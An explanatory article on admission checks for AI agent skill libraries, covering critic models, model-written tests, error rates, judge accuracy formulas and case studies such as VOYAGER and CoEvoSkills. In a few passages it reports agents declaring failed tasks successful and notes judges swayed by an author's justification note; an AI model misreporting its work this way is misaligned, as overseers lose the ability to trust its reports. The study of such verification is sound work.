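# Self-verification and model-written tests as admission checks for new agent skills

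## What a skill library is and what an admission check decides

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands or code, reading the results, and continuing until it concludes that the task is finished. By default, the agent keeps nothing from one session to the next. If it worked out how to total a supplier's invoices yesterday, it has to work it out again today, with the same amount of computation and the same chance of a mistake. Since 2023, researchers have built agents that write down procedures they have found and store them outside the model for use in later tasks.

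A *skill* is a stored, reusable procedure, and the *skill library* is the store from which the agent retrieves skills for later tasks. The model that writes a skill can be wrong, so before storing it, most systems apply an *admission check*, a test or judgement that decides whether the candidate skill enters the library. Many papers call this check a gate. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, treats the boundary between candidate and admitted skills as the most important in the whole process. Agents can easily produce plausible skills, but the library improves only if something filters them.

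Some evidence suggests that skills agents write for themselves need filtering. On SkillsBench, a benchmark that runs agents with and without skills, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) quotes SkillsBench figures in which self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with using no skill. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), quoting the same benchmark earlier in the year, gave a loss of only 1.3 points. The size of the loss is unsettled, but neither figure supports using self-written skills by default.

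### Code functions and instruction packages

The older kind of skill is a code function. The Minecraft-playing agent of Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, stored functions with names like `craftStoneShovel()`. Here is an invented one for an agent that does office work:

```python
import csv

def total_sales(path):
    """Return the total sales in a CSV file."""
    with open(path) as f:
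        rows = list(csv.reader(f))
    return sum(float(row[3]) for row in rows[1:13])
```

The function opens a file of comma-separated values, skips the header line, and adds up the fourth column of the next twelve lines (Python counts from zero).

The newer kind is an instruction package: a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a name and a description at the top of the file and leaves the rest to the author, who may add scripts, reference documents and templates. A small invented package might contain this:

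```markdown
---
name: sales-summary
description: Totals sales files. Use when someone asks for a sales figure.
---
1. Find the column that holds the sale amount.
2. Run scripts/total.py on that column.
3. Check that the number of rows added matches the file.
```

The two kinds overlap. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a package for PDF documents that includes a Python script for listing a form's fields, which the agent can run without first reading it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts skills by whether text, code or both accompany the main instructions. A skill differs from an ordinary software tool mostly in its history. Li considers the same Python function a tool if somebody supplies it ready-made, and a skill if the agent proposes it, revises it and has to get it admitted.

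The validator that comes with the SKILL.md standard checks only the header and the naming rules, so a skill package can pass even if every instruction in it is wrong.

### From one task to the library

Suppose a user asks the office agent for the total of a sales file. In the attempt, the agent writes some code, runs it, reads the error message, repairs the code and gets an answer. In the next step, extraction, the agent or a second call to a model turns the working code into a candidate skill by giving it a name, a description, and a parameter in place of the file's path. A lot depends on this step because it has to turn a solution to one task into a procedure for many. The VOYAGER prompt instructs the model to make its functions "generic and reusable". Other designs wait for more evidence. Hu, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills*, built a library for an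 agent that operates desktop software, and their system creates a skill only after it has five recorded attempts at the task.

The candidate then goes through the admission check. If it fails, the agent revises or drops it. If it passes, the system stores it, usually with its description as the search key.

When a later task arrives, the agent looks for skills whose descriptions resemble it. Some systems score how similar the texts are and give the agent the closest few. Under the SKILL.md format, the agent sees the name and description of every installed skill from the start and opens a skill's full text only when it seems relevant. The agent then runs the function or follows the instructions, and it may write a new skill that calls the old one. For example, it could add a function `commission(path)` that returns five per cent of `total_sales(path)`.

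### Three things a pass might mean

People take "the skill passed its check" to mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the program ran without crashing. A stronger one is that the task at hand succeeded. The claim that matters for a library is that the skill will work on the other tasks it is meant to cover.

An agent might write the skill `total_sales` for a file with twelve monthly rows and the amounts in the fourth column. The code runs and returns the right total for that file, but it can fail on other files. If a file has thirty rows, the skill adds the first twelve, ignores the other eighteen, and returns a believable number with no error. If the fourth column holds quantities, it adds up quantities.

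This is an *overfit skill*, one that passes the check it was built against but fails on other tasks within the scope set by its description. If the description read "totals a twelve-row file with amounts in the fourth column", the same code would be correct, though much less useful. An admission check therefore has to test the code against its description, and running it only on the original task doesn't do that.

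*SKILL-KD* (2026) traces how an agent's spreadsheet skill changed as the agent edited it without access to the history of earlier edits. The skill grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for specific cell ranges such as P6:Q6 and C4:F6. Each of these repairs recorded a real failure and was correct in isolation.

An agent can also load a skill, ignore it, and still complete the task, so success doesn't show that the skill helped. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) separates five things that evaluations tend to conflate: whether the agent could see the skill, whether a search ranked it highly, whether the agent loaded it, whether the agent followed it, and how the task turned out. The problem is manageable for a code function, because anyone can call the function directly and compare its output with the right answer. But an instruction package does nothing until an agent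 reads it, so the result reflects the whole run, not just the package.

For that reason, Chettupalli and Dingari count a skill as worthwhile only if it raises the agent's average score by more than a margin fixed in advance. They measure this by running the same agent on the same fresh task with and without the skill. A package of accurate advice fails this test if the model would have followed the advice anyway, so whoever builds a check for instruction packages has to decide whether to require correctness or improvement.

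### Counting the errors

A check can go wrong in two directions. To count how often it does, researchers need some way of knowing which skills are really sound, and they normally use *ground-truth tests*: trusted tests that the agent never sees. Take 100 candidate skills, of which the ground-truth tests show 60 to be sound and 40 flawed, and suppose the check sorts them like this:

| | Sound skill | Flawed skill |
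|---|---|---|
| **Check admits it** | 54 correct accepts | 10 false accepts |
| **Check rejects it** | 6 false rejects | 30 correct rejects |

A *false accept* is a flawed skill that the check lets in, and a *false reject* is a correct skill that it keeps out. The *false-accept rate* is the share of flawed candidates that pass, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. *Pass precision* is the share of passing candidates that are correct, here 54 out of 64, or 84%.

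It is easy to mix these two up, and they can come apart badly. Keep the check exactly as it is and attach it to a weaker agent, only 20 of whose 100 candidates are sound. The check now admits 18 sound skills and 20 flawed ones. Its false-accept rate is still 25%, but pass precision has dropped to 47%, and more than half of the new library is flawed. In general, if *s* is the share of candidates that are sound, *a* the false-accept rate and *r* the share of sound candidates that the check rejects, then

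pass precision = *s*(1 − *r*) / [*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*].

Pass precision measured on one agent is therefore weak evidence about another agent, unless the two produce sound candidates at about the same rate. It also needs to be compared with a baseline, because a check that admitted everything in the first example would score 60%.

Most agents can revise a rejected skill and resubmit it, which gives a flawed skill more chances to pass. If it had an independent 25% chance of passing each time, it would be admitted within four attempts 68% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a revision may remove the flaw, but retries still make it more likely that a bad skill is admitted. Chettupalli and Dingari found that a useless skill resubmitted twenty times passed a check that did not adjust for retries in 42.4% of cases.

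A working system has no ground-truth tests, so its builders judge checks by task outcomes instead. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian et al., 2026) attaches a list of checkable criteria to each skill and compares the resulting verdict with the task's outcome. Criteria that pass a failed run are probably too permissive, and criteria that reject a successful run may be too strict. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in a check, but it would miss `total_sales` as long as the files had twelve rows, because the verdict and the outcome would agree.

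### The kinds of check

Automated admission checks get their verdicts from three sources. A *critic* is a language model that reads the task and a record of what happened, and judges whether the skill achieved its goal. *Model-written tests* are executable assertions, written by a language model, that compare a skill's output with an expected result. For example, a test might assert that `total_sales("march.csv")` equals 1840. An *environment check* reads a success signal from the simulator, website, shell or robot in which the skill ran.

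Two surveys from 2026 categorize verification differently. Li lists seven forms: execution tests and trial runs, a judging model, votes among several models, formal audits, rollback when recent tasks get worse, thresholds on later usefulness, and security screening. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares nineteen ways of creating skills by what happens before a skill is stored. Eleven use unit tests (small automated tests of a piece of code), alone or with another check, and two have no check.

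Both schemes classify model-written tests and signals from the environment together as execution. This hides where the standard of success came from, which is the most important thing to know when judging a check. A model that has misread a task can write a test containing the same misreading, and the skill will pass it. A shop website's record of an order does not depend on how the model read the task, so it can reveal that the skill placed the wrong order. Neither kind of execution check settles whether a skill generalises, which is why Li rates their coverage as narrow.

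The labels for individual systems are also less reliable than they look in the tables. Both surveys list VOYAGER under unit tests, but its own paper describes a second instance of GPT-4 acting as critic, which Jiang and colleagues correctly list as self-verification. For Trace2Skill, which distils skills from records of past runs, Badhe and colleagues list unit tests, while Li lists a judging model. For EvoSkill, which evolves skills from failed runs, Badhe and colleagues list a judging model, while Li lists unit tests. The original paper is a safer source for anyone who wants to copy a system's check.

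### Why a wrong admission can cost more than a wrong answer

A flawed skill can do more damage than a wrong answer to one task, because it can spoil every task that retrieves it, including tasks unlike the one it came from. In Hu and colleagues' run on the image editor GIMP, the agent fetched skills both for the tasks that had created them and for other tasks. They note that fetching a skill does not prove it changed the result. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents sequences of related tasks, comes closer to showing harm, because it found that later tasks often inherited the same flaw once an incorrect skill was in the library.

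A flawed skill can also affect new skills that call it. With a pass precision of 84%, a new skill that calls three library skills has about a 60% chance of calling only sound ones, if flaws are independent. Checking the new skill may not help much. For example, `commission` gives the right answer on the twelve-row file, so it passes too, and the library now has two wrong entries. *SkillOps* (2026) calls such defects "skill technical debt", which may leave each skill working in isolation but still harm later retrieval, composition and execution.

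A false reject usually does less harm than a false accept, because the agent can solve the problem again and its next success yields another candidate. This favors a strict check, though one that rejects every candidate leaves the agent with no skills to reuse. Some false accepts also do little harm, because no task ever calls for them. The harm from a flawed skill depends on how often agents retrieve it before somebody removes it, and on how often it fails when they do. `total_sales` could do a lot of harm because its description matches any request for a sales total, and when it fails it still returns a number, so the error is easy to miss.

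## Asking a language model whether the skill worked

A critic is the easiest admission check to build because it takes only a prompt asking a language model whether the skill worked. Nobody has to write a test, so the check works even on tasks nobody foresaw. VOYAGER, the Minecraft agent from 2023, set the pattern for skill libraries. Wang and colleagues published its prompts in full, so readers can see what information its critic received.

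### How VOYAGER admits a skill

Minecraft has no set goal, so one prompt has GPT-4 propose a task at a time, such as mining iron ore or killing a zombie. Another prompt gives GPT-4 the five most relevant skills from the library and has it write a JavaScript function that does the task. The function then runs in the game, producing progress messages (for instance, that a chestplate needs seven more iron ingots) and sometimes interpreter errors.

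After the run, a separate instance of GPT-4, the critic, receives the task and the agent's current state. It has to reason first, then return a verdict and, for a failure, some advice. The reply has a fixed format, as in this invented example:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "The task asks for 3 iron ingots. The inventory holds 1.",
  "success": false,
  "critique": "Smelt 2 more raw iron in the furnace."
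}
```

If `success` is true, the system stores the function in the library, indexed by a short description written by GPT-3.5, and requests a new task. If it is false, the system adds the advice to the next code-writing prompt, along with the old code, the messages and the errors. After four rounds without a pass, the agent drops the task, though it may come up again later.

A function therefore enters the library after one successful run in one place, and no step of the loop tries it anywhere else first.

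### What the critic reads

The critic's prompt lists the biome, the time of day, nearby blocks, the agent's health, hunger, position, equipment and inventory, and the contents of any chests. It also includes the task and some general advice on how to do it. It doesn't include the code, the error messages, or any information about the agent's state before the run.

Leaving out the code keeps plausible-looking code from influencing the critic. However, the critic then can't detect a function that works only by coincidence. It would pass `total_sales` from the twelve-row file because the total is right and the critic doesn't see the line that stops after twelve rows.

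Leaving out the earlier state is harder to defend. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the agent has rotten flesh in its inventory, and the sample answer treats this as proof that it killed a zombie. In another, a full hunger bar is proof that it ate. This reasoning fails when the flesh or the full hunger bar was there before the run. An agent still carrying rotten flesh from an earlier fight would pass "kill 1 zombie" whatever its new function did. Wang and colleagues report no such case, but the critic could make this error by following the examples. Showing it the inventory from before the run would remove most of the problem.

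A later system did make a mistake of this kind. In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), a model proposes skills together with the conditions for counting them as achieved, and a judge model decides which proposals to admit. An audit compared the conditions of admitted skills with hand-verified conditions over at least 150 episodes per skill. The only discrepancies came from skills for killing creatures in the game Craftax-Classic. Their conditions counted a creature's disappearance as a kill, but the game also removes creatures that are out of the agent's view.

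VOYAGER deals with another weakness, that its critic can read only text, by restricting the tasks. The task-proposing prompt rules out anything that would need a look at the screen, such as placing four torches, along with all building, planting and trading. The code-writing prompt also mentions that the completeness check depends on the final inventory. The restriction is sensible, but it means that the critic's record in VOYAGER comes from tasks selected for being easy to check.

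In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) gave the critic screenshots, replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, set the agent to build poles, walls, stairs, portals and pyramids, and checked every verdict by hand. The critic passed 20 of the 50 builds, and 18 of those were correct, a precision of 90%. It wrongly passed 2 of the 32 failed builds, and both were among the four pyramids it passed. Fifty builds are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but it isn't surprising that the errors were on pyramids, which have three tiers and dozens of blocks to verify, rather than on poles.

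### What the 73% figure measures

When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer distinct items, a bigger loss than from removing any other kind of feedback. The item count measures exploration. The experiment didn't measure whether the critic keeps bad skills out of the library, because nobody ran the stored functions against ground-truth tests.

The version without a critic also differed in several ways. It had no verdict and no advice, and it spent four rounds of code-writing on every task, including those it had finished in the first. At that pace, a run of 160 rounds has room for 40 tasks, whereas the full system found 63 items in 160 rounds. Some of the 73% probably comes from rounds wasted on finished tasks.

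A different experiment comes closer to measuring the quality of the skills. The researchers put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. With its library, VOYAGER solved each task in all three attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without it, the agent needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed once. The library held enough working code to save time, but it is still unclear how many of its functions were flawed, since the agent could rewrite any that broke.

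The paper describes only one error by the critic, a false reject. The critic sometimes failed to recognize string, which a spider drops when killed, as a sign of success. This does not show that false accepts were rare.

False rejects are easy to notice because the agent gets stuck on a task that its log shows it completed, but a false accept has no visible effect until a later task calls the function.

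### A judge without an answer key

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple mathematical answer to how good a critic could be in principle. It studies systems that improve a written skill by proposing revisions and keeping those that score better. Such systems normally score revisions against an answer key, and the paper examines when a judge model could replace that key.

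They start by assuming that a judge with no reference answer works out its own and approves the candidate if the two agree, so it can grade a question only as well as it can solve it. Suppose a question has *k* possible answers, and the judge finds the right one with probability *c*, which they call its competence. When the judge is wrong, assume it is equally likely to choose any of the *k* − 1 wrong answers, independently of the candidate answer. The judge then approves a right answer with probability *c*. It approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-accept rate is (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1).

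To combine the two rates, they use the *AUC* (area under the curve). It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5. For a judge that only approves or rejects, it comes to

AUC = ½ (1 + true-pass rate − false-accept rate) = ½ (1 + *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)).

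With four possible answers, a judge that solves 60% of the questions approves 60% of right answers and 0.4/3, or 13%, of wrong ones, so the AUC is 0.73. Under the formula, the AUC exceeds 0.5 only if *c* exceeds 1/*k*, here 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing. More possible answers raise the AUC, because two independent mistakes are then less likely to match. In free text, where they would almost never match, the same judge would reach 0.80.

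This result depends mostly on the assumption that the judge's errors are independent of the author's. If the true-pass rate stays at 60% but the judge repeats the author's mistakes half the time, the AUC drops to ½ (1 + 0.6 − 0.5) = 0.55. (The 60% must then be the judge's success rate only on questions the author got right, because the judge can be right at most half the time on the others.) If 60% of the candidates are correct, pass precision falls from 87% to 64%, compared with 60% from admitting every candidate.

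This is the problem with using one model as both author and critic. Code can be wrong in countless ways, which should favor the judge according to the formula, but two copies of a model don't spread their mistakes evenly across them. If the model mistakes the fourth column for the sales amount when it writes `total_sales`, it will probably do so again when it checks the total.

### Trying the formula on real judges

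Chen and colleagues first recorded a judge's scores during ordinary runs of a skill optimizer, without using the scores in any decision. Claude Haiku answered the questions and Claude Sonnet judged the answers. The judge's scores had an AUC of 0.46 on multiple-choice questions from research mathematics, no better than chance. The AUC was 0.86 on free-text factual questions and 0.74 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

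Part of the factual score reflected the difficulty of the questions. Easy questions get more right answers, so a judge can beat chance by giving high scores on easy questions and low scores on hard ones, without reading the answers. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes this effect. It lowered the factual score to 0.74 and barely changed the mathematics score, at 0.49. Sonnet could solve only 27% of the mathematics problems itself, and guessing among the five options would give 20%. Four judges from other model lines showed the same pattern, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57 in mathematics and 0.67 to 0.80 on facts.

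The researchers treat the formula as an upper limit, since random noise and shared errors lower a real judge's score. Four of five comparisons stayed within the limit. The exception was Haiku judging GPQA, which scored 0.79 against a limit of 0.69. In that comparison each question had only one answer, so the researchers could not remove the effect of difficulty.

Judges then decided which revisions to keep. In this experiment, a false accept is a revision that a judge kept even though it made the skill worse, and a false reject is an improvement that a judge rejected.

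| Task | What decides | Final score | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer key | 0.908 | 0 | 0 |
| | Judge with AUC 0.74 | 0.825 | 0 | 0.44 |
| | Judge with AUC 0.62 | 0.842 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| | Random choice | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Research mathematics | Answer key | 0.363 | 0 | 0 |
| | Judge with AUC 0.43 | 0.238 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Random choice | 0.350 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

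Only the judge with an AUC of 0.74 was reliably better than chance. It admitted no harmful revisions, while the other two admitted a third and a half of them, respectively. But the better judge also rejected 44% of the improvements, and its final skill scored no better than one built from random decisions. The factual results average three runs and the mathematics results two, so the exact rates mean little, but there is stronger support for the general finding that a judge can keep out harmful revisions without improving the final skill. This is less of a problem for a skill library than for most systems, since wrongly rejecting a revision usually does little harm.

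### What to show the critic

The formula covers questions with a single right answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. VOYAGER's critic could check the agent's inventory. Counting four logs there is much easier than writing a program to collect them, so a critic with such evidence can judge success more accurately than its ability to solve the task would suggest.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found this gap between checking and solving across nine benchmarks. Verification helped more on tasks like Sudoku, where a finished grid is quick to check, than on factual recall, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. The previous result, in which facts went well and mathematics badly, seems to conflict with this, but the two studies used different kinds of mathematics. Lu and colleagues used school and competition problems,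 while the earlier study used research problems that the judge could hardly solve.

Evidence helps only if the critic looks at the right part of it. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected 681 runs in which agents had used skills, and set aside 203, 47 successful and 156 failed, for testing judges. Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on the successes and its accuracy on the failures, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 48%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59%. When Sonnet could open the files and inspect them with tools, it still scored only 57% and approved 105 of the 156 failures. Newer models may well do better, but lack of access to the evidence was plainly not the main thing limiting accuracy.

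A written inspection procedure did help. The judge had to list what it would check, where the evidence should be and what would count as proof, then carry out the checks and record the findings before giving a verdict. After the researchers refined the procedure on misjudged runs from other tasks, false accepts fell from 105 to 71, still a rate of 46%, while false rejects rose from 9 to 13. The refinement also mattered. When judges had to pick one of ten attempts at a task, they picked a successful one 34% of the time with no procedure, 30% with the first draft and 46% with the final version.

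A model may judge an agent's work better without seeing the agent's own account of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell real successes from failures that the agent had reported as successes. On simulated customer-service tasks, no judge got above an AUC of 0.65, even when given the full specification of the correct outcome. The best single prompt left out the agent's closing message. In a second test, on tasks in simulated apps, the prompt included a rule that a few lines of code could enforce: a run that only reads data cannot have completed a task that requires changing it. GPT-4o's AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.54, which is barely better than chance.

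*Skill-Use* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow their skills, uses fixed rules wherever they work and calls a judge only for the rest. The judge gets one yes-or-no question at a time, with only the file or the part of the record relevant to it, and must decide from what the agent did, not what it said it would do. The judge rules on each question twice, and once more if the two rulings disagree. The same approach would suit an admission check, because "Did this skill work?" combines many questions, and a critic can answer it without having looked into any of them.

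For an instruction package, a critic can also read the package itself. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) uses a judge model to rate a SKILL.md file on, for example, whether the instructions are specific and in order, and whether the examples cover realistic requests. This catches bad writing that a format checker misses. The rating can't show that the procedure works, and scores varied between judge models, so a pass mark set for one judge doesn't carry over to another.

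### Whether to use a different model

A model that judges its own work might favor its own style or repeat its own mistakes. The evidence for the second problem is much stronger.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether models favor their own code. Eight models judged about 2,700 Java and Python functions, seeing only a description and the code. People wrote some of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. Tests then determined which functions were correct. Seven of the models showed no preference for their own code. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own functions somewhat more than others', but the paper classes the effect as negligible.

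They also report that the judges overrated code by models and underrated code by people, but their measure could not have shown human code as overrated. It subtracts the share of functions that passed the tests from the share that the judge approved, and all the human functions passed. In a fairer comparison, using only correct code, GPT-4-turbo approved about 53% of the human Java functions, against 72% of all correct Java functions. Even that gap might reflect the difficulty of the problems, since models tend to get the easier ones right.

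The evidence for shared mistakes is clearer. Lu and colleagues had 37 models check their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from other families. They measured the benefit as pass precision minus the share of all solutions that were correct, which is the improvement over admitting everything. Self-checking gave the smallest benefit and checking across families the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers and those of models in the same family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers one accepted from the other.

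One reason may be that strong models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from two older model families. An error that survives one check will often survive another by the same model. None of the nine benchmarks involved writing code, so applying this to skills is a small extrapolation, though nothing about the mechanism is specific to mathematics.

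Using a critic from a different vendor may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. But it also found more shared errors among accurate models, which are the ones people want as critics. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which had judges choose the better of two responses, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and models built specifically for making decisions.

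A panel of critics has the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. A builder can't spot these cases by looking for disagreement because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a mistake that every model makes consistently leaves no contradiction.

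A critic from another model family is still the better default, since it costs little and the studies disagree only about how much it helps. A builder can measure what matters most, which is how often the critic approves this particular author's mistakes.

### Screening a critic before using it

Measuring a critic's accuracy requires a batch of candidate skills, some of them flawed, written by the agent that will use the library, and ground-truth tests that identify the flawed ones. The critic judges every candidate, but its verdicts don't affect which skills enter the library. Its false-accept rate, the share of flawed skills it passes, already includes any errors it shares with the agent. If the skills it passes are no more likely to be sound than those in the whole batch, the critic is not useful as a filter.

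Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 84% when Chen and colleagues counted only the questions it finished within its length limit, and 63% when they counted unfinished ones as failures. It scored 55% on a similar but newer set of questions, which were less likely to have been in its training data.

Artificial bugs also make a critic look more reliable than it is. Crupi and colleagues automatically introduced bugs into correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both approved. Each model rejected at least 88% of the broken versions. Yet GPT-4-turbo had approved half of the incorrect Java functions that a model had written. In a sample of such false accepts, 37% came from bugs that the judge overlooked, which is the only cause that planted bugs test for. Another 32% came from code elsewhere in the project that the judge could not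 see, and 27% from ambiguous descriptions.

It also helps to test the critic with changes that should not affect its verdict. When the same researchers rewrote correct functions without altering what they did, for example by renaming a variable, GPT-4-turbo withdrew its approval from 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of code judges, leaves the code unchanged and attaches a long note in which the author justifies it. If the verdict changes, the critic is responding to the note rather than the code.

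Critics can do reasonably well on narrow questions. In *EvoSpatial* (2026), a judge that helps manage a library of spatial reasoning skills agreed with people on 84% of the skill records in an audit, accepted 9% of the unsupported ones, and gave the same verdict again 90% of the time. These figures are far better than those for whole agent runs, but they can't be assumed to hold for a different agent or a vaguer question.

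A builder who has another check can limit the damage from a mediocre critic by requiring a candidate to pass both. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that this can never raise the false-accept rate above that of the other check alone, however bad the critic is, because every admitted candidate has still passed the other check. Requiring both does cause extra false rejects. If passing either one is enough, the false-accept rate can't fall below that of the other check alone, and it can rise, because a flawed skill that fails its tests still gets into the library if the critic approves it.

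## Having the model write tests for its own skill

For code skills, tests are the most common check used alongside or instead of a critic. An agent working by itself usually has only a model to write them. Tests have advantages over a critic's verdict because each one records exactly what it checked, takes almost no effort to rerun, and gives the same result however persuasive the code looks. But each test includes an expected result, and the test is wrong if the model gets that result wrong.

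### How the check works

Suppose the office agent needs a function that totals sales over a range of months. Its description reads, "Return total sales from month `first` to month `last`, including both. January is month 1."

The model starts by working out what the description implies. A range of several months should include its first and last month, and a range from a month to itself should return that month's sales. The model then chooses inputs, works out the result each should give, and writes the pairs as assertions:

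```python
sales = [100, 200, 300, 400]
assert sales_between(sales, 1, 3) == 600
assert sales_between(sales, 2, 2) == 200
```

The system runs the skill and the assertions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't damage anything important. If an assertion fails, the model gets the error message, revises the skill and tries again. The system adds the skill to the library once every assertion passes, or drops it after too many failed attempts.

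Requiring a skill to pass every test only makes sense if the tests are right. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had eleven models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude 3, write tests for 470 short Python problems from the HumanEval, MBPP and APPS collections, then ran the tests on correct solutions. When the models saw only the task description, 72% of their tests were right, but all the tests for a problem were right only 48% of the time. Requiring a full pass would therefore have rejected a correct function about half the time, and the agent would then have changed the function to match the faulty test. The rejection rate is probably lower for today's much stronger models, and the researchers also made the set harder by leaving out the problems that every model could solve.

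Of the wrong tests that GPT-4 wrote from HumanEval descriptions, 99% had a valid input but the wrong expected result.

### From CodeT to SkillWeaver

Earlier systems dealt with wrong tests in different ways. CodeT, which Bei Chen and colleagues published in 2022, chose among candidate programs and kept no library. A model wrote many programs for a task and many tests based only on the task description. CodeT ran every program on every test, grouped the programs that passed the same tests, and favored groups with many programs and many passed tests. One wrong test did little harm because few programs were likely to pass it.

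*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), known as LATM, came closer to a skill library. Tianle Cai and colleagues had GPT-4 write a reusable Python function from a few solved examples of a task, then write tests from other solved examples. The model wrote the test code, but the expected answers came from the dataset. This is much safer than having the model supply the answers itself, but an agent exploring by itself rarely has solved examples.

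SkillWeaver, by Boyuan Zheng and colleagues (2025), has an agent explore a website and write functions that operate it. A model makes up arguments, such as a search term, for a new function, and the system tries the function on the site. These tests often have no exact value to check the result against, so they can find crashes more easily than wrong results.

*SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026), which builds skills from scientific resources, has a similar limit. Its tests check that a skill runs according to its declared interface and, where necessary, that it works with infrastructure such as a computing cluster. If live resources are unavailable or expensive, the system uses artificial data to check that the skill accepts all its arguments and gives stable output, so a function that consistently returned the wrong total could pass.

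### What CoEvoSkills hides from its tester

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, put more effort into separating the tests from the skill. One session of a model, the generator, writes an instruction package with scripts and uses it to do the task. Another session, the verifier, writes assertions about the output files. Both sessions run the same model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2.

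The verifier receives the task description, the input data, any background documents, the output files and its own earlier tests. It doesn't receive the skill, the generator's reasoning or the benchmark's ground-truth tests. It therefore can't copy a bug from the code into its tests, but it could copy one from the output, because it already has the output files from the first run when it writes its first tests.

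If an assertion fails, the generator revises the skill using the verifier's list of failures, likely causes and suggested changes, while the tests stay fixed. If every assertion passes, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the ground-truth tests. The process ends if the skill passes them all. Otherwise, the generator is told only that the skill failed, and the verifier has to write harder tests without knowing what was wrong. The process allows at most five rounds of ground-truth testing and fifteen repairs.

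The hidden tests bring a ground-truth signal into the loop, even though the paper at one point describes its diagnostics as working "without ground-truth signals". They determine when to stop and when the verifier has to write harder tests. If no version passes them all, the system keeps the one with the highest hidden score. The case study attributes the agent's change of method to repeated "75%" feedback, but under the stated procedure the agent should learn only whether it passed. An agent working on a new task in an office would have no hidden tests to provide this signal.

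The paper's averages also allow an estimate of how well the verifier's tests worked as an admission check. The ground-truth tests ran only after a version had passed all the verifier's tests. They ran an average of 2.4 times per task across 85 tasks, or about 204 times, and 75 tasks ended in a full pass. So only about 37% of the versions that passed every model-written test were correct. Hard tasks lower this figure because they count several times, but it is still far too low to admit skills based on the verifier's tests alone.

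The tests were much more useful as feedback. On SkillsBench, agents with the finished skills passed 71.1% of tasks, against 30.6% without skills. When Zhang and colleagues removed the verifier, the pass rate was only 41.1%, even though the generator was still told whether each version had passed the ground-truth tests. An agent that just read the background documents did about as well (42.4%). Each of these two comparisons rests on a single run.

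No experiment kept the verifier but removed the ground-truth tests, so we can't tell from the 71.1% what model-written tests can achieve alone. The nearest comparison is an automated version of Anthropic's skill-creator, in which the agent designed, ran and graded its own test cases for at least three rounds. It reached 34.1%, though it also differed from the full system in other ways.

In one task, the agent had to find a planet's orbital period to five decimal places from measurements of a star's brightness. The verifier calculated the period itself and accepted any answer within 1% of its own. All fifteen of its tests passed, but the answer failed a ground-truth test because it wasn't precise enough. Later, with stricter tests, the verifier rejected an answer of 3.24156 days because its own method gave 3.24158. The stricter tolerance couldn't help much because the verifier's expected value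 was less accurate than the agent's answer.

### Where the expected value comes from

The same problem can arise in a single line of code. Suppose the model writes the sales function like this:

```python
def sales_between(sales, first, last):
    """Return total sales from month first to month last, including both."""
    return sum(sales[first - 1:last - 1])
```

A Python slice stops just before its end position, so this function leaves out the last month. The slice should be `sales[first - 1:last]`. Here are two possible tests:

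```python
# Written after reading the code or running it
assert sales_between([100, 200, 300, 400], 1, 3) == 300   # passes

# Worked out from the description
assert sales_between([100, 200, 300, 400], 1, 3) == 600   # fails
```

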